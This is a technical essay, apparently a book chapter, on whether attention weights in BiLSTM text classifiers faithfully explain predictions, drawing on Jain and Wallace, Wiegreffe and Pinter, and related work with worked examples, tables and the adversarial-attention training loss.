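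Var(z) = Σ_t (α_t − 1/T)² · Σ_t (u_t − ū)² / (T − 1)

*Moments of Magic Squares* (2026) credits this standard result about randomly permuted sums to Wald and Wolfowitz, and *An Introduction to Permutation Processes* (2024) proves it for a more general kind of sum. For attention weights, let A be the first sum in the formula and B the second. After a shuffle, the squared deviation of the weight at any position from 1/T averages A/T. Since the deviations sum to zero, a high weight at one position makes the others slightly lower on average, and the product of the deviations at two different positions averages −A/(T(T − 1)). Adding the contributions of all positions and pairs gives AB/(T − 1).

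Either factor can make the variance small. A is zero when every weight is 1/T, and B is zero when every token score is the same. In both cases, shuffling does not change the logit.

The formula is easier to interpret as a standard deviation. If one position has all the weight, the shuffled logit has the same standard deviation as the token scores. If ten words in a 179-token review share the weight equally, the logit's standard deviation is about 31% of that of the token scores. Spreading attention over even a few words therefore makes the logit considerably less sensitive to which words receive it.

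The permutation test measures distance from the original prediction, however, and the original logit can be far from ū. The average squared change in the logit is

AB/(T − 1) + (z − ū)²

The second term is large when the model has put its attention weight on the few positions with extreme scores. Suppose a discharge summary of 1,858 tokens has ten positions with a token score of 5 and the rest have −2. If the ten positions share all the attention equally, the probability of diabetes is 0.993. After a shuffle, the logit is typically within about 0.2 of −1.96, so the probability falls to around 0.12. Almost every shuffle changes the prediction, although the shuffled logits differ little from one another. Jain and Wallace suspected this mechanism in positive Diabetes cases.

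The sigmoid can make any remaining change hard to see in the prediction. Near a probability p, a small change in the logit changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. The same small change in the logit therefore produces a TVD about 25 times smaller when the classifier is confident, and these classifiers are often confident.

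### Two texts with the same heatmap

Two invented four-word texts show how much depends on the token scores. Both have attention weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85, so their heatmaps are identical and the last word stands out.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | −4.2, −4.6, −4.4, −4.8 | 0, 0, 0.1, −5.6 |
| Original probability of "positive" | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Standard deviation of the shuffled logit | 0.18 | 1.95 |
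| Probability when a shuffle moves the 0.85 | 0.010 to 0.014 | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Probability with all weight on the first word | 0.015 | 0.5 |

Moving all the weight to the first word gives a JSD of about 0.59 from the original weights in both texts. In Text A, this changes the probability by 0.006, within the 0.01 limit Jain and Wallace set for their search. Every possible set of weights stays within that limit in Text A, because all four token scores correspond to probabilities between 0.008 and 0.015. In Text B, the same move changes the prediction from near certainty to a probability of 0.5.

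Text B also shows that the heatmaps from a large set of equivalent weights can all look similar. In both texts, the weights that give exactly the same output form a two-dimensional set. But only the last word in Text B has a strongly negative token score, so every member of the set gives that word a weight of about 0.85, and the members differ only in how they divide the rest among the other three words. Even with the tolerance of 0.01, the last word's weight must be at least 0.71. A heatmap that singles out this word is therefore a good guide to how the output layer reached the prediction, although a reader would have to check the token scores to know that.

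### Models that hardly need attention

Predictions might also stay the same when the attention weights change because learned weights add little to the model's performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a uniform baseline, the same BiLSTM trained with every attention weight fixed at 1/T so that the output layer always received the average of the hidden states. They compared its F1 with the base model's.

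| Dataset | Base model | Uniform baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention adds little or nothing in three of the six tasks. They drop AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later experiments, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and keep SST as a borderline case. SST's difference of 0.009 is practically the same as the 0.008 for 20 Newsgroups, which amounts to about three of 334 test texts, so the numbers alone are hardly a reason to treat SST differently. Diabetes has the largest difference, which fits the exceptional behavior of its positive cases when the weights are shuffled.

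Sun and Lu's experiments support the same conclusion. Sun and Lu divide the attention scores by a number λ before the softmax, and a very large λ makes the weights almost equal. With an LSTM encoder and λ = 10,000, accuracy was 81.4% on SST and 88.4% on IMDb. Their best results with any λ were 82.0% on SST and 88.4% on IMDb.

But Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline shows only that some model can do without learned attention. A model trained with learned weights may still rely on them. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* by imposing uniform weights either throughout training and testing or only at test time. On IMDb, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points in the first case and by 6.3 in the second. On Yelp reviews, it fell by 0.5 and 6.3. On SST, the two losses were similar, at 1.0 and 0.8. The trained IMDb and Yelp models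 therefore did use their attention weights, even though the tasks could be learned almost as well without them. So the baseline is a good reason to choose other test cases, but it does not show whether a particular trained model's weights explain its predictions.

Uniform weights at test time give a logit of exactly ū, the value around which the shuffled logits scatter. Unsurprisingly, then, shuffling lowered the same IMDb model's score by 5.1 points, close to the 6.3-point drop with uniform weights.

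### Hidden states that resemble one another

Token scores will be similar if the hidden states are. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argue that this is a potential reason why attention in LSTM models does not explain predictions. They measure similarity by conicity, which is the average cosine between each hidden state of a text and the mean of all its hidden states:

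conicity = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A conicity near 1 means that all the hidden states lie in a narrow cone, and any weighted average of them must lie in the same cone. Mohankumar and colleagues measured the conicity of a one-layer LSTM on 14 datasets and compared it with that of vectors pointing in random directions. These are the results for some of them:

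| Dataset | LSTM hidden states | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| IMDb | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| bAbI task 1 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Anemia | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The hidden states are clearly more alike than random vectors, but the cones they form are not especially narrow. A conicity of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees between a typical hidden state and the mean, and 0.45 to about 63 degrees.

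Conicity also doesn't directly measure the spread of the token scores, which is what matters in the algebra. The output layer depends only on the component of a hidden state along θ. If the two hidden states are (10, 1) and (10, −1) and θ = (0, 5), the conicity is 0.995, but the token scores are 5 and −5, and moving all the attention weight from the first token to the second changes the probability from 0.993 to 0.007. If the hidden states are (1, 3) and (1, −3) and θ = (5, 0), the conicity is only 0.32, but both token scores are 5 and the attention weights make no difference. High conicity therefore makes insensitivity to the weights more likely, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

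Comparing datasets supports this. Yelp and the first bAbI task have nearly the same conicity, 0.53 and 0.56. Yet when Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention weights in their own models, accuracy fell by 7.8 points on Yelp and by at least about 67 points on each of three bAbI tasks. CNN's conicity is among the lowest in the table, as its sensitivity to shuffling would suggest, but Anemia's is nearly the same. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and different Yelp tasks, but the differences in conicity are much too small to explain such a contrast.

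In Mohankumar and colleagues' models, punctuation marks received 28.6% of the attention on Yelp and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, though they made up only about 11% of the tokens. A full stop contains no information about a restaurant, but Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that its hidden state may summarize the sentence before it. They also removed hidden states in order of attention until the decision changed, as Serrano and Smith had done. In several datasets, they had to remove a large fraction. In question answering, the decision changed quickly because the attention was on the words of the answer, which the model needed.

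Sun and Lu's smallest λ was 0.001. Dividing the attention scores by it multiplies the differences between them by 1,000, so nearly all the weight should fall on a single position. With an LSTM encoder, accuracy was still 79.8% on SST and 87.7% on IMDb. When the model used word embeddings directly, without an encoder, accuracy fell to 55.3% and 55.5%, not far above chance. These results also hint that one LSTM hidden state usually carries enough information about the whole text, whereas one word usually does not. They are not conclusive, because such extreme weights could also have made the model without an encoder harder to train, and Sun and Lu report only one run for each setting.

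### Attention as a gate

Vashishth and colleagues offer a different explanation, which depends on how many texts the model receives. A gate in a neural network multiplies a signal by a number computed from the input, and so controls how much of the signal passes. Vashishth and colleagues start from this general form:

f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here f(X) is the signal, σ(g(X)) is the gate, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. Their proposition is that attention over a single text can be interpreted as such a gate. To prove it, they let f return the hidden states unchanged, let g compute the attention scores, and replace σ with a softmax. This gives α_t h_t at each position, and the classifier then sums these products.

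The reduction does not hold for tasks with two texts, because the attention scores over one text also depend on the other. In natural language inference, for example, the model scores the words of the premise using a hidden state from the hypothesis. In machine translation, the scores depend on the current state of the decoder, which generates the translation word by word. Vashishth and colleagues infer that weights in single-text tasks "cannot be interpreted as attention" and so do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. They think this explains the findings of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith.

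They tested the contrast by replacing the attention weights in all three kinds of task. The table shows the results for one common attention mechanism. The scores are accuracies, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | Original score | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
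| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (inference) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN (questions) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary (translation) | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

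Performance falls far less in single-text tasks than in the others when attention weights are uniform in training and testing. Vashishth and colleagues put the average relative loss at 0.1% in single-text tasks, 49.5% in text-pair tasks and 51.2% in translation. Their own results give about 0.6% rather than 0.1% for single-text tasks, but the correction hardly affects the comparison.

People also judged whether attention heatmaps were sensible, meaning that the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. For each of two tasks, they saw 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. On IMDb, shuffling reduced the share of sensible heatmaps from 84% to 12%, but the share of correct predictions fell only from 91% to 84%. A sensible heatmap therefore did not show that the IMDb model needed those particular weights. On bAbI, by contrast, the share of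 correct predictions fell from 98% to 24%.

### Does the gating argument hold?

The proposition is true only in a loose sense, because the softmax makes each weight depend on every hidden state in the text, whereas an ordinary sigmoid gate can open or close at one position without affecting the rest. More importantly, even if the weights are a gate, it does not follow that changing them will leave the prediction unchanged. Texts A and B could come from the same single-text classifier and get the same weights from the same gate. Shuffling is harmless in one and drastic in the other because their token scores differ, and the proposition does not restrict token scores.

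Real models provide counterexamples too. The Diabetes classifier has only one input text, so its attention is a gate by this definition, yet shuffling often changes its positive predictions a lot. The losses of 5 to 8 points on IMDb and Yelp are also larger than we would expect if the weights were irrelevant.

A gate may still explain a prediction. If it let through only one word's information, and the hidden state mainly represented that word, the gate would reveal a good deal about what the output layer had used. Sun and Lu describe the same kind of mechanism as a fixed query used to find the most informative word in each text, and the mathematics is compatible with both descriptions.

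Vashishth and colleagues give the example "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The words "great", "too" and "bad" received the most attention. They take this as evidence of gating because the words point to different sentiments. But attention weights are never negative, and the token scores determine which class a position supports, so a model that weighed praise against a complaint would also need to attend to both.

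The contrast with text pairs comes partly from how the models work. In the basic inference model, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise's hidden states, so the hypothesis can influence the prediction only by changing the attention weights. Uniform weights remove that influence, and accuracy on SNLI drops to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three classes. Attention is therefore indispensable in this model, but this doesn't show that the words with the most attention are the reason for the prediction, since any mechanism would appear indispensable if it were the only connection to half of the input.

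Translation is a somewhat better test because uniform weights stop the decoder from focusing on different words at different steps, although they still give it an average of the whole source sentence. A model trained with uniform weights kept about two-thirds of its BLEU score on Multi30k but less than a third on News Commentary.

The number of texts may also matter for a reason that has more to do with the encoder than with gates. In sentiment classification, the question is the same for every text, so a BiLSTM can learn to copy the evidence for its prediction into many hidden states. In question answering, the encoder processes the article separately from the question. It has no information about which of the many names will be the answer, so it cannot copy that answer into every hidden state. The attention mechanism has to select the relevant hidden states once the question is available.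 This would make token scores similar in sentiment classification and different in question answering. It would also explain why Mohankumar and colleagues' question-answering models failed so soon after losing the words with the most attention.

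## Does the existence of alternatives refute an explanation?

That a prediction survives very different attention weights is a fact about one classifier and one text. To conclude from it that the weights do not explain the prediction, Jain and Wallace needed a further argument. It relies on exclusivity and has four steps:

1. Explaining a prediction by its attention weights means claiming that the model made the prediction because it attended to these words rather than to others.
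2. If the claim is true, attending to very different words should change the prediction.
3. For many texts, very different weights give practically the same prediction.
4. For those texts, one therefore cannot say that the model made its prediction because it attended as it did.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept step 3 because they also found very different weights for some tasks. They question whether step 2 holds for every kind of explanation, and whether weights from a shuffle or a search represent attention the model could have produced. They trace step 2 to 2017 work by Andrew Ross and colleagues, which Jain and Wallace cite, and interpret the step as requiring that a prediction have only one correct explanation or a few closely related ones.

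Jain and Wallace add that alternative weights that give the same prediction are "equally plausible as explanations". Their argument therefore involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether this output depends on these weights, which we can answer using only the trained model and the text. To answer the second, whether an equally good model could attend to different words, we have to find such a model.

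### The exchange on Medium

In the joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), one author from each side, summarized the blog posts that preceded the formal reply. In one post, Pinter argued that "explanation" can mean many things, including a story people invent afterwards to justify an action. Pinter also objected that rank correlation is not always appropriate, that the experiments lacked baselines, and that counterfactual distributions are not counterfactual weights. "Weights" here seems to mean the learned parameters of the attention mechanism. Jain and Wallace had invented new attention distributions without showing that any parameters would produce them.

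Jain replied in his own post that he and Wallace had assumed any explanation must be faithful but had not made this clear enough. He acknowledged that rank correlations ignore the size of the weights, and that a long tail of small weights can artificially lower the correlations. He agreed that the attention mechanism, rather than the heatmap, is the proper unit of analysis, but asked why people then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used. The revised version of Jain and Wallace's paper contains similar concessions.

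### Weights that no model computed

The main objection in the published reply is that an attention distribution is "not a primitive". The attention mechanism computes the weights, and training adjusts its parameters together with those of the encoder and the output layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the reason for treating the weights as an explanation was that the model had learned to attend to the heavily weighted words. Replacing the weights by hand removes the connection between the weights and what the model learned and, in their view, degrades the model.

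The best answer to this objection is that an intervention can show what an output depends on even if training would never produce the altered state. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a blog post on causal methods for studying neural networks, makes the general point that isolating causal factors requires systematically varying a model's components and observing the effects. Leave-one-out also relies on unnatural cases. A review without the word "waste" may be a text that nobody would write, yet Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the experiments that use this method. (In leave-one-out, though, the whole model processes the altered text, whereas replaced weights bypass the attention mechanism.)

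This answer is especially strong for Text A, the invented four-word text with nearly equal token scores. The model's prediction would be practically the same whatever the attention mechanism did, so it is false that the model predicted "negative" because its attention was on the last word. This is so whether or not the mechanism could have computed other weights.

The intervention is also fairly safe in this classifier, because any new weights still give a logit that is an average of the same token scores. In a deeper network, later layers might respond to an unfamiliar average in ways that never occur in normal use. Interchange interventions, the main subject of the Stanford AI Lab post, reduce this risk by replacing an internal value with one that the same network computed for another input. For attention, one could use the weights that the mechanism computed for another real text of the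 same length, although it would not compute those weights for this text.

However, defending interventions in general does not justify all of Jain and Wallace's evidence. An output depends on the weights if some change in the weights would change the output. The adversarial search looks for changes that leave the output almost unchanged, and both kinds of change can exist for the same text. For "tedious overlong film", shifting most of the weight to "overlong" barely changes the prediction, but putting all of it on "film" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.029 to 0.269. The output therefore depends on the weights even though the search succeeds.

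Step 2 of the argument is too strong as a general rule, because a sum can depend on its parts even though other parts would give the same total. For example, two soups at 8 euros each and a steak at 24 euros come to 40 euros, and so do five soups, but the bill still depends on what the guests order. The quantities correspond to the attention weights and the prices to the token scores. The example still supports Jain and Wallace's warning about heatmaps, since a list of quantities without prices does not show which dish made the bill high.

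For a binary classifier, the range of possible predictions is a direct and easily computed measure of how much the prediction depends on the attention weights. The prediction is most extreme when all the weight is on the position with the lowest or highest token score. For "tedious overlong film", the range is 0.018 to 0.269, so no weights could make the classifier classify the text as positive. In Text B, where only the last word has a strongly negative token score, the range is 0.004 to 0.525. Shuffling comes closer to measuring dependence than the adversarial search does, because it samples changes without regard to their effect on the prediction.

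### Can anyone intervene on attention alone?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, question whether such interventions are possible. They apply the interventionist account of causal explanation from the philosophy of science, on which one variable explains another if changing the first would change the second in a stable pattern. Testing for such a pattern requires a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while leaving the other causes of the outcome as they were. They argue that nobody can change attention in this way, and that attention layers over text therefore cannot provide causal explanations.

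If Grimsley and colleagues are right, Jain and Wallace's replacement weights would not reveal what a prediction depends on, and a better adversary would not give the original weights a causal meaning. They recommend looking for non-causal explanations instead. Pragmatic theories, for example, treat an explanation as a relevant answer to a why-question, while psychological theories focus on the sense of understanding it gives a person.

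Their conclusion seems too strong for the small classifier in this dispute. Because Jain and Wallace's shuffling procedure changes the attention distribution while keeping the hidden states and output layer unchanged, the result is a valid causal claim about the distribution as a whole.

Statements about individual words are harder to justify. The weights must sum to 1, so lowering the weight on "waste" raises at least one other weight, and the effect on the prediction could come from either change. The weight also applies to a hidden state, not to the word alone. People read heatmaps word by word, so these difficulties affect the use of attention that Jain and Wallace set out to test.

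### One set of parameters for every text

Wiegreffe and Pinter propose to repair the experiment by requiring model-consistency. Alternative weights α′ are model-consistent if one set of parameters φ produces them on all inputs:

α′(x) = att_φ(enc_φ(x)) for every input x

Here enc_φ is the encoder and att_φ is the attention mechanism, which must compute the weights from the hidden states that enc_φ produces. To serve as an adversary, the model with parameters φ must also give nearly the same predictions as the base model but have very different attention. Researchers can check this only on the texts they have.

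Jain and Wallace showed that for many individual texts, an alternative attention distribution preserves the prediction. Model-consistency requires a single model whose alternative distributions preserve the predictions for all the texts. Jain and Wallace's search treated each text separately, so it could move the attention to "was" in one review and to "film" in the next, with no rule connecting the two choices. A model-consistent adversary needs a rule it can apply to any review, including those it did not see in training.

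Model-consistency is in one respect the looser condition, because the parameters φ include those of the encoder and the output layer, so the hidden states can change along with the attention. A new model might learn to copy the information from "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and then attend mainly to "was". Its attention weights would correctly show where its output layer got the information, and the base model's weights on "waste" might also be correct for the base model. Finding such a model would prove that an equally good model can attend elsewhere, but it would leave open whether the base model's output depends on the base model's attention weights.

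### Do models with the same predictions reason alike?

The new model counts as evidence against the base model's heatmap only under an additional assumption. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* calls it the Model Assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this is true, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions cannot be faithful. An adversarially trained model is then a counterexample, and the paper cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's work as a way to construct one.

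The assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way is doubtful. One program can calculate 6 × 4 by adding four sixes, and another by looking up the answer in a table. They always give the same result, but a faithful explanation should describe them differently. Two classifiers with the same predictions may also use different evidence, especially on texts that repeat their verdict many times. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* presents the assumption as underlying existing research and leaves the question of whether it is valid to later work.

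The paper connects Jain and Wallace's test with another principle, the Prediction Assumption, which states that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A faithful method should therefore not explain such decisions in very different ways. Jain and Wallace compare two heatmaps for the same text with almost the same output, but the attention mechanism produced only one of them, and the other came from the search. If the question is whether the mechanism's own weights are faithful, this apparent violation does not yet count against them. A more direct test would compare the mechanism's weights on two slightly different reviews that receive the same prediction.

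*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* also criticizes refuting explanation methods by counterexample. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model's reasoning, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. The paper recommends instead measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular tasks, models, groups of inputs or even single inputs. Jain and Wallace's ε-max JSD gives each text a graded score, but it measures how far the attention weights could move without affecting the prediction, not how much the prediction depends on them.

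### One explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that finding another explanation does not make the original one false. People use attention scores, they say, as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". They add that the alternatives in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples highlight a different token of the correct type. This suggests that some of the "adversarial" weights fell on other evidence for the answer.

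The three-word text shows that this objection is partly right. With the original weights, the hidden state at "tedious" contributes −2.8 to the logit of −3.5, or 80%. With weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, "overlong" would contribute 75% of the logit. Both calculations give a negative prediction, but the model performed only the first, so only the original weights belong in an accurate record of how it made this prediction. If an explanation should describe how the model calculated its output, Jain and Wallace are wrong to claim that the two sets of weights are equally plausible as explanations.

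The claim that alternatives refute an explanation is more defensible if an explanation should identify what made a difference. A commuter may truthfully say that she arrived at nine because she took the train. But if the bus would also have brought her there at nine, taking the train made no difference to when she arrived. Someone reconstructing a calculation needs to know which weights the model used, while someone asking what would have changed the prediction needs to know whether other weights would have led to a different result.

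Multiplying each attention weight by its token score partly answers Jain's question about which valid cause the model used, because it gives each hidden state's contribution to the logit. A heatmap shows only the weights, so it can mislead when the token scores vary. Neither the weights nor the contributions show which words shaped a hidden state.

Wiegreffe and Pinter reject exclusivity as a requirement for plausible explanations, but not altogether. They say that plausible explanations need human evaluation, and that Jain and Wallace did not consult human judges. But Jain and Wallace ask which words are responsible for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter connect this question with the demand that people understand the model as a whole, and they call the exclusivity requirement "well-defined" in that context. They write that if a model can produce several very different sets of attention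 weights for the same prediction, attention analysis does not explain how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is considerably weaker once Jain and Wallace limit their claim to faithful explanation, because people's ability to accept several plausible explanations no longer counts against that claim. Wiegreffe and Pinter also require that a model be able to produce the alternatives. A single trained classifier cannot do this, because it computes only one set of weights for each text, so they must mean that training could produce another model of the same kind with different attention. That is reasonable to investigate, but the restaurant bill example counts against this version of exclusivity too, because the possibility of other routes to the same result does not make a description of the actual route unfaithful.

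### How much variation is normal?

The reply also objects to searching for new weights for each text separately, since each search can exploit the many combinations of weights that give the same result. This objection is fair if the conclusion is about what models could learn, but less convincing if the question is whether one prediction depends on its weights, since a heatmap also concerns a single text. Jain made this point by asking about papers that show a handful of heatmaps.

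Wiegreffe and Pinter add that Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much two attention distributions normally differ. A JSD of 0.5 would be less impressive if two ordinary training runs regularly produced differences of that size. To measure this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, which determine the initial parameters. For each text, they plotted the largest divergence from the base model's attention, grouping the texts by the base model's maximum attention weight. Jain and Wallace had plotted the divergence of their adversarial weights in the same way.

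On SST, the attention was surprisingly stable across seeds. The search on individual texts had found much larger differences than training normally produces, so the baseline makes Jain and Wallace's SST result look more unusual. On Diabetes, the attention for negative cases varied greatly between seeds. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider the adversarial results less impressive for these texts, because ordinary retraining can also produce such differences.

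But variation between seeds is also evidence about exclusivity. All eight models are model-consistent by construction, and none was trained to attend differently from the base model. If they make similar predictions with very different attention, then equally good models can attend elsewhere even without adversarial training. The seed baseline therefore makes the divergences found by the adversarial search less remarkable, but it supports Jain and Wallace's general position better than the search did. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge in their joint talk that high variance between seeds can count against using attention for faithful explanation.

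I would also expect such variation in negative Diabetes cases, because a summary without evidence of diabetes may contain no passage more relevant than the others. The variation is therefore weak evidence about the positive cases.

### Where the two sides later agreed

By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed on several points. Both teams had wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions, and both had found adversarial distributions, though with varying success. They also agreed that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and the model. In their plain-language account, Wiegreffe and Pinter had likewise warned against a single answer for all cases. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe added that faithfulness is difficult to evaluate because nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, so researchers must persuade their audience that the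 properties they test are meaningful. Exclusivity is one such property, and the experiments alone do not show that a faithful explanation must have it.

Jain and Wiegreffe also collaborated on a system that builds faithfulness into the architecture. It uses attention scores above a threshold to select part of the text as the explanation, then classifies the text from that selection. If the classifier receives only the selected words, they are certainly the words it used. A different selection from the same text might well lead to the same prediction, but that would not change what the classifier received. The system's choice of the words it selected would still need explaining.

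## Training an adversarial model end to end

Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated the search for different attention weights by training a whole new classifier. They trained it to match the base model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the base model's. Because a single model computes all the new weights, they are model-consistent.

### Normal variation between training runs

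Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds, and the variation in their attention is the baseline for judging an adversarial model. Attention was stable across seeds on SST but not in negative Diabetes cases. The stability on SST is surprising because the classifier performs almost as well there with uniform weights. The plots show the largest JSD that any of the eight models reached on each text, so they somewhat overstate how far a single retrained model would typically be from the base model.

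Madhyastha and Rishabh Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, independently reached similar results with ten seeds per model. They used Sarthak Jain and Wallace's code and most of the same datasets, and also found Diabetes among the less stable datasets and SST among the more stable. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important words changed from one seed to another. In one example, two convolutional sentiment classifiers made the same correct prediction with high confidence but attended to completely different words.

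One of Madhyastha and Jain's measures is the KL divergence, which can be larger in long texts because the attention weights there can be much smaller. This may explain part of the contrast between Diabetes and SST. But they also compared which words were in the top 20% by attention, and again found the attention unstable.

They found the same kind of instability in two other explanation methods, gradients and LIME, which approximates a model's behavior near one text with a simple linear model. Either attention, gradients and LIME are all unreliable, or models trained from different seeds really rely on different words. Averaging each model's parameters over the course of training made the attention much more similar across seeds, with almost no loss of accuracy, so at least part of the variation comes from the training procedure.

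### The adversarial loss

The adversarial protocol has two steps. Wiegreffe and Pinter first train a base model in the ordinary way and save its predictions and attention weights. They then train a second model of the same architecture, with its own encoder, attention mechanism and output layer, to minimize this loss for each text:

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The subscript a stands for the adversary and b for the base model. The TVD term penalizes the adversary when its predictions differ from the base model's. The KL term lowers the loss when the adversary's attention differs from the base model's. The loss does not include the correct labels, so the adversary learns the task only by copying the base model, including its mistakes.

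Suppose the base model gives the words in "tedious overlong film" attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the adversary gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The KL divergence is then 1.78. If the token scores were still −4, −3 and −1, the probability of "positive" would rise from 0.029 to 0.223, a TVD of 0.19. With λ = 0.001, the attention term would lower the loss by 0.0018, which is less than the 0.19 added by the TVD, so the change would raise the loss overall.

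However, the adversary has its own encoder, which can learn to carry information from "tedious" and "overlong" into the hidden state at "film". If the token score there becomes −3.5, the logit is −3.5 again, the TVD is zero and the loss is −0.0018, slightly better than the zero loss of an exact copy. Jain and Wallace's search could not find this solution because it kept the hidden states fixed.

The hyperparameter λ sets how much the predictions may change for a given increase in the distance between the attention distributions. With λ = 0.001, an extra unit of KL lowers the loss as long as it raises the TVD by less than 0.001. A larger λ puts more weight on different attention relative to matching predictions. The useful values of λ are small because the TVDs are small, usually a few hundredths.

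KL divergence has no upper limit. If the adversary puts all its weight on a word that the base model gives a weight of 0.01, the KL divergence is 4.6. If the base model's weight is one in a million, it is 13.8. The JSD is close to its maximum in both cases, at 0.665 and 0.693. With a large λ, the attention term can therefore outweigh the prediction term in the loss. This is why Amini and Kosseim later replaced KL with JSD in the loss and dropped λ. Wiegreffe and Pinter train with KL but report their results in JSD.

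### How to read the trade-off curve

Each value of λ produces one adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter average its JSD and TVD from the base model over all test texts and plot the averages as a point, with JSD (the change in attention) on the horizontal axis and TVD (the change in predictions) on the vertical axis. A line joins these points. The same plot shows the models from other random seeds, the uniform baseline and Jain and Wallace's per-instance adversaries.

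A convex curve stays low over most of its length and rises only toward the right. Training can then change the attention a lot before the predictions change much, so the attention is easy to manipulate. If the curve is concave, rising steeply at first and then leveling off, even a moderate change in attention changes the predictions a lot. Wiegreffe and Pinter count a steep early rise in favor of attention as a faithful explanation.

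The shape of a curve does not show how much the predictions change. If a concave curve peaked at a TVD of 0.01, all the adversaries would have made nearly the same predictions as the base model. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe warn that even a fast rise may not support attention as an explanation if the differences on the vertical axis are small and the attention varies greatly between seeds.

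### Different attention at almost no cost

For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter chose the adversary with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4. The table shows these four models, with the base model's F1 for comparison. The last two columns, also for comparison, give the values for an adversary with λ = 0, which was trained to match the base model's predictions but not to change its attention.

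| Dataset | λ | F1 (base model) | TVD (λ = 0) | JSD (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 (0.775) | 0.015 (0.012) | 0.409 (0.098) |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.942 (0.938) | 0.017 (0.008) | 0.481 (0.056) |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.823 (0.831) | 0.036 (0.032) | 0.514 (0.075) |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.906 (0.902) | 0.014 (0.011) | 0.405 (0.043) |

All four adversaries classify the test texts about as well as the base models, but their attention is quite different. A JSD of 0.41 would result from moving about 59% of the attention weight to words that previously had none. For the SST adversary, the equivalent share is 74%.

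Some of the TVD is ordinary copying error, because a separate model will never exactly match the base model on texts outside its training data. The models with λ = 0 provide a measure of this error. On SST it was 0.032, and the large change in attention added only 0.004. The change added 0.003 on Diabetes and IMDb, and 0.009 on Anemia, the largest increase. If the maximum TVD in this code is 0.5, as Amini and Kosseim's description of it implies, these increases correspond to average shifts in probability of about 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

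The models with λ = 0 also learned attention close to the base model's, even though the loss did not reward this. On Diabetes, their average JSD was only 0.098, although attention in the negative cases, which are most of the dataset, had varied greatly between seeds. One possible reason is that exact probabilities are more informative than labels and so restrict what the new model can learn. Another is that the two models started from the same random parameters, though Wiegreffe and Pinter do not say whether they did.

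### Increasing λ

An appendix to the paper gives the results for all 47 combinations of dataset and λ. The differences between datasets are much clearer at higher values of λ than in the selected models.

| Dataset | λ = 0.001: JSD / TVD / F1 | λ = 0.01: JSD / TVD / F1 | F1 with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.646 / 0.051 / 0.690 | 0.693 / 0.069 / 0.643 | 0.706 |
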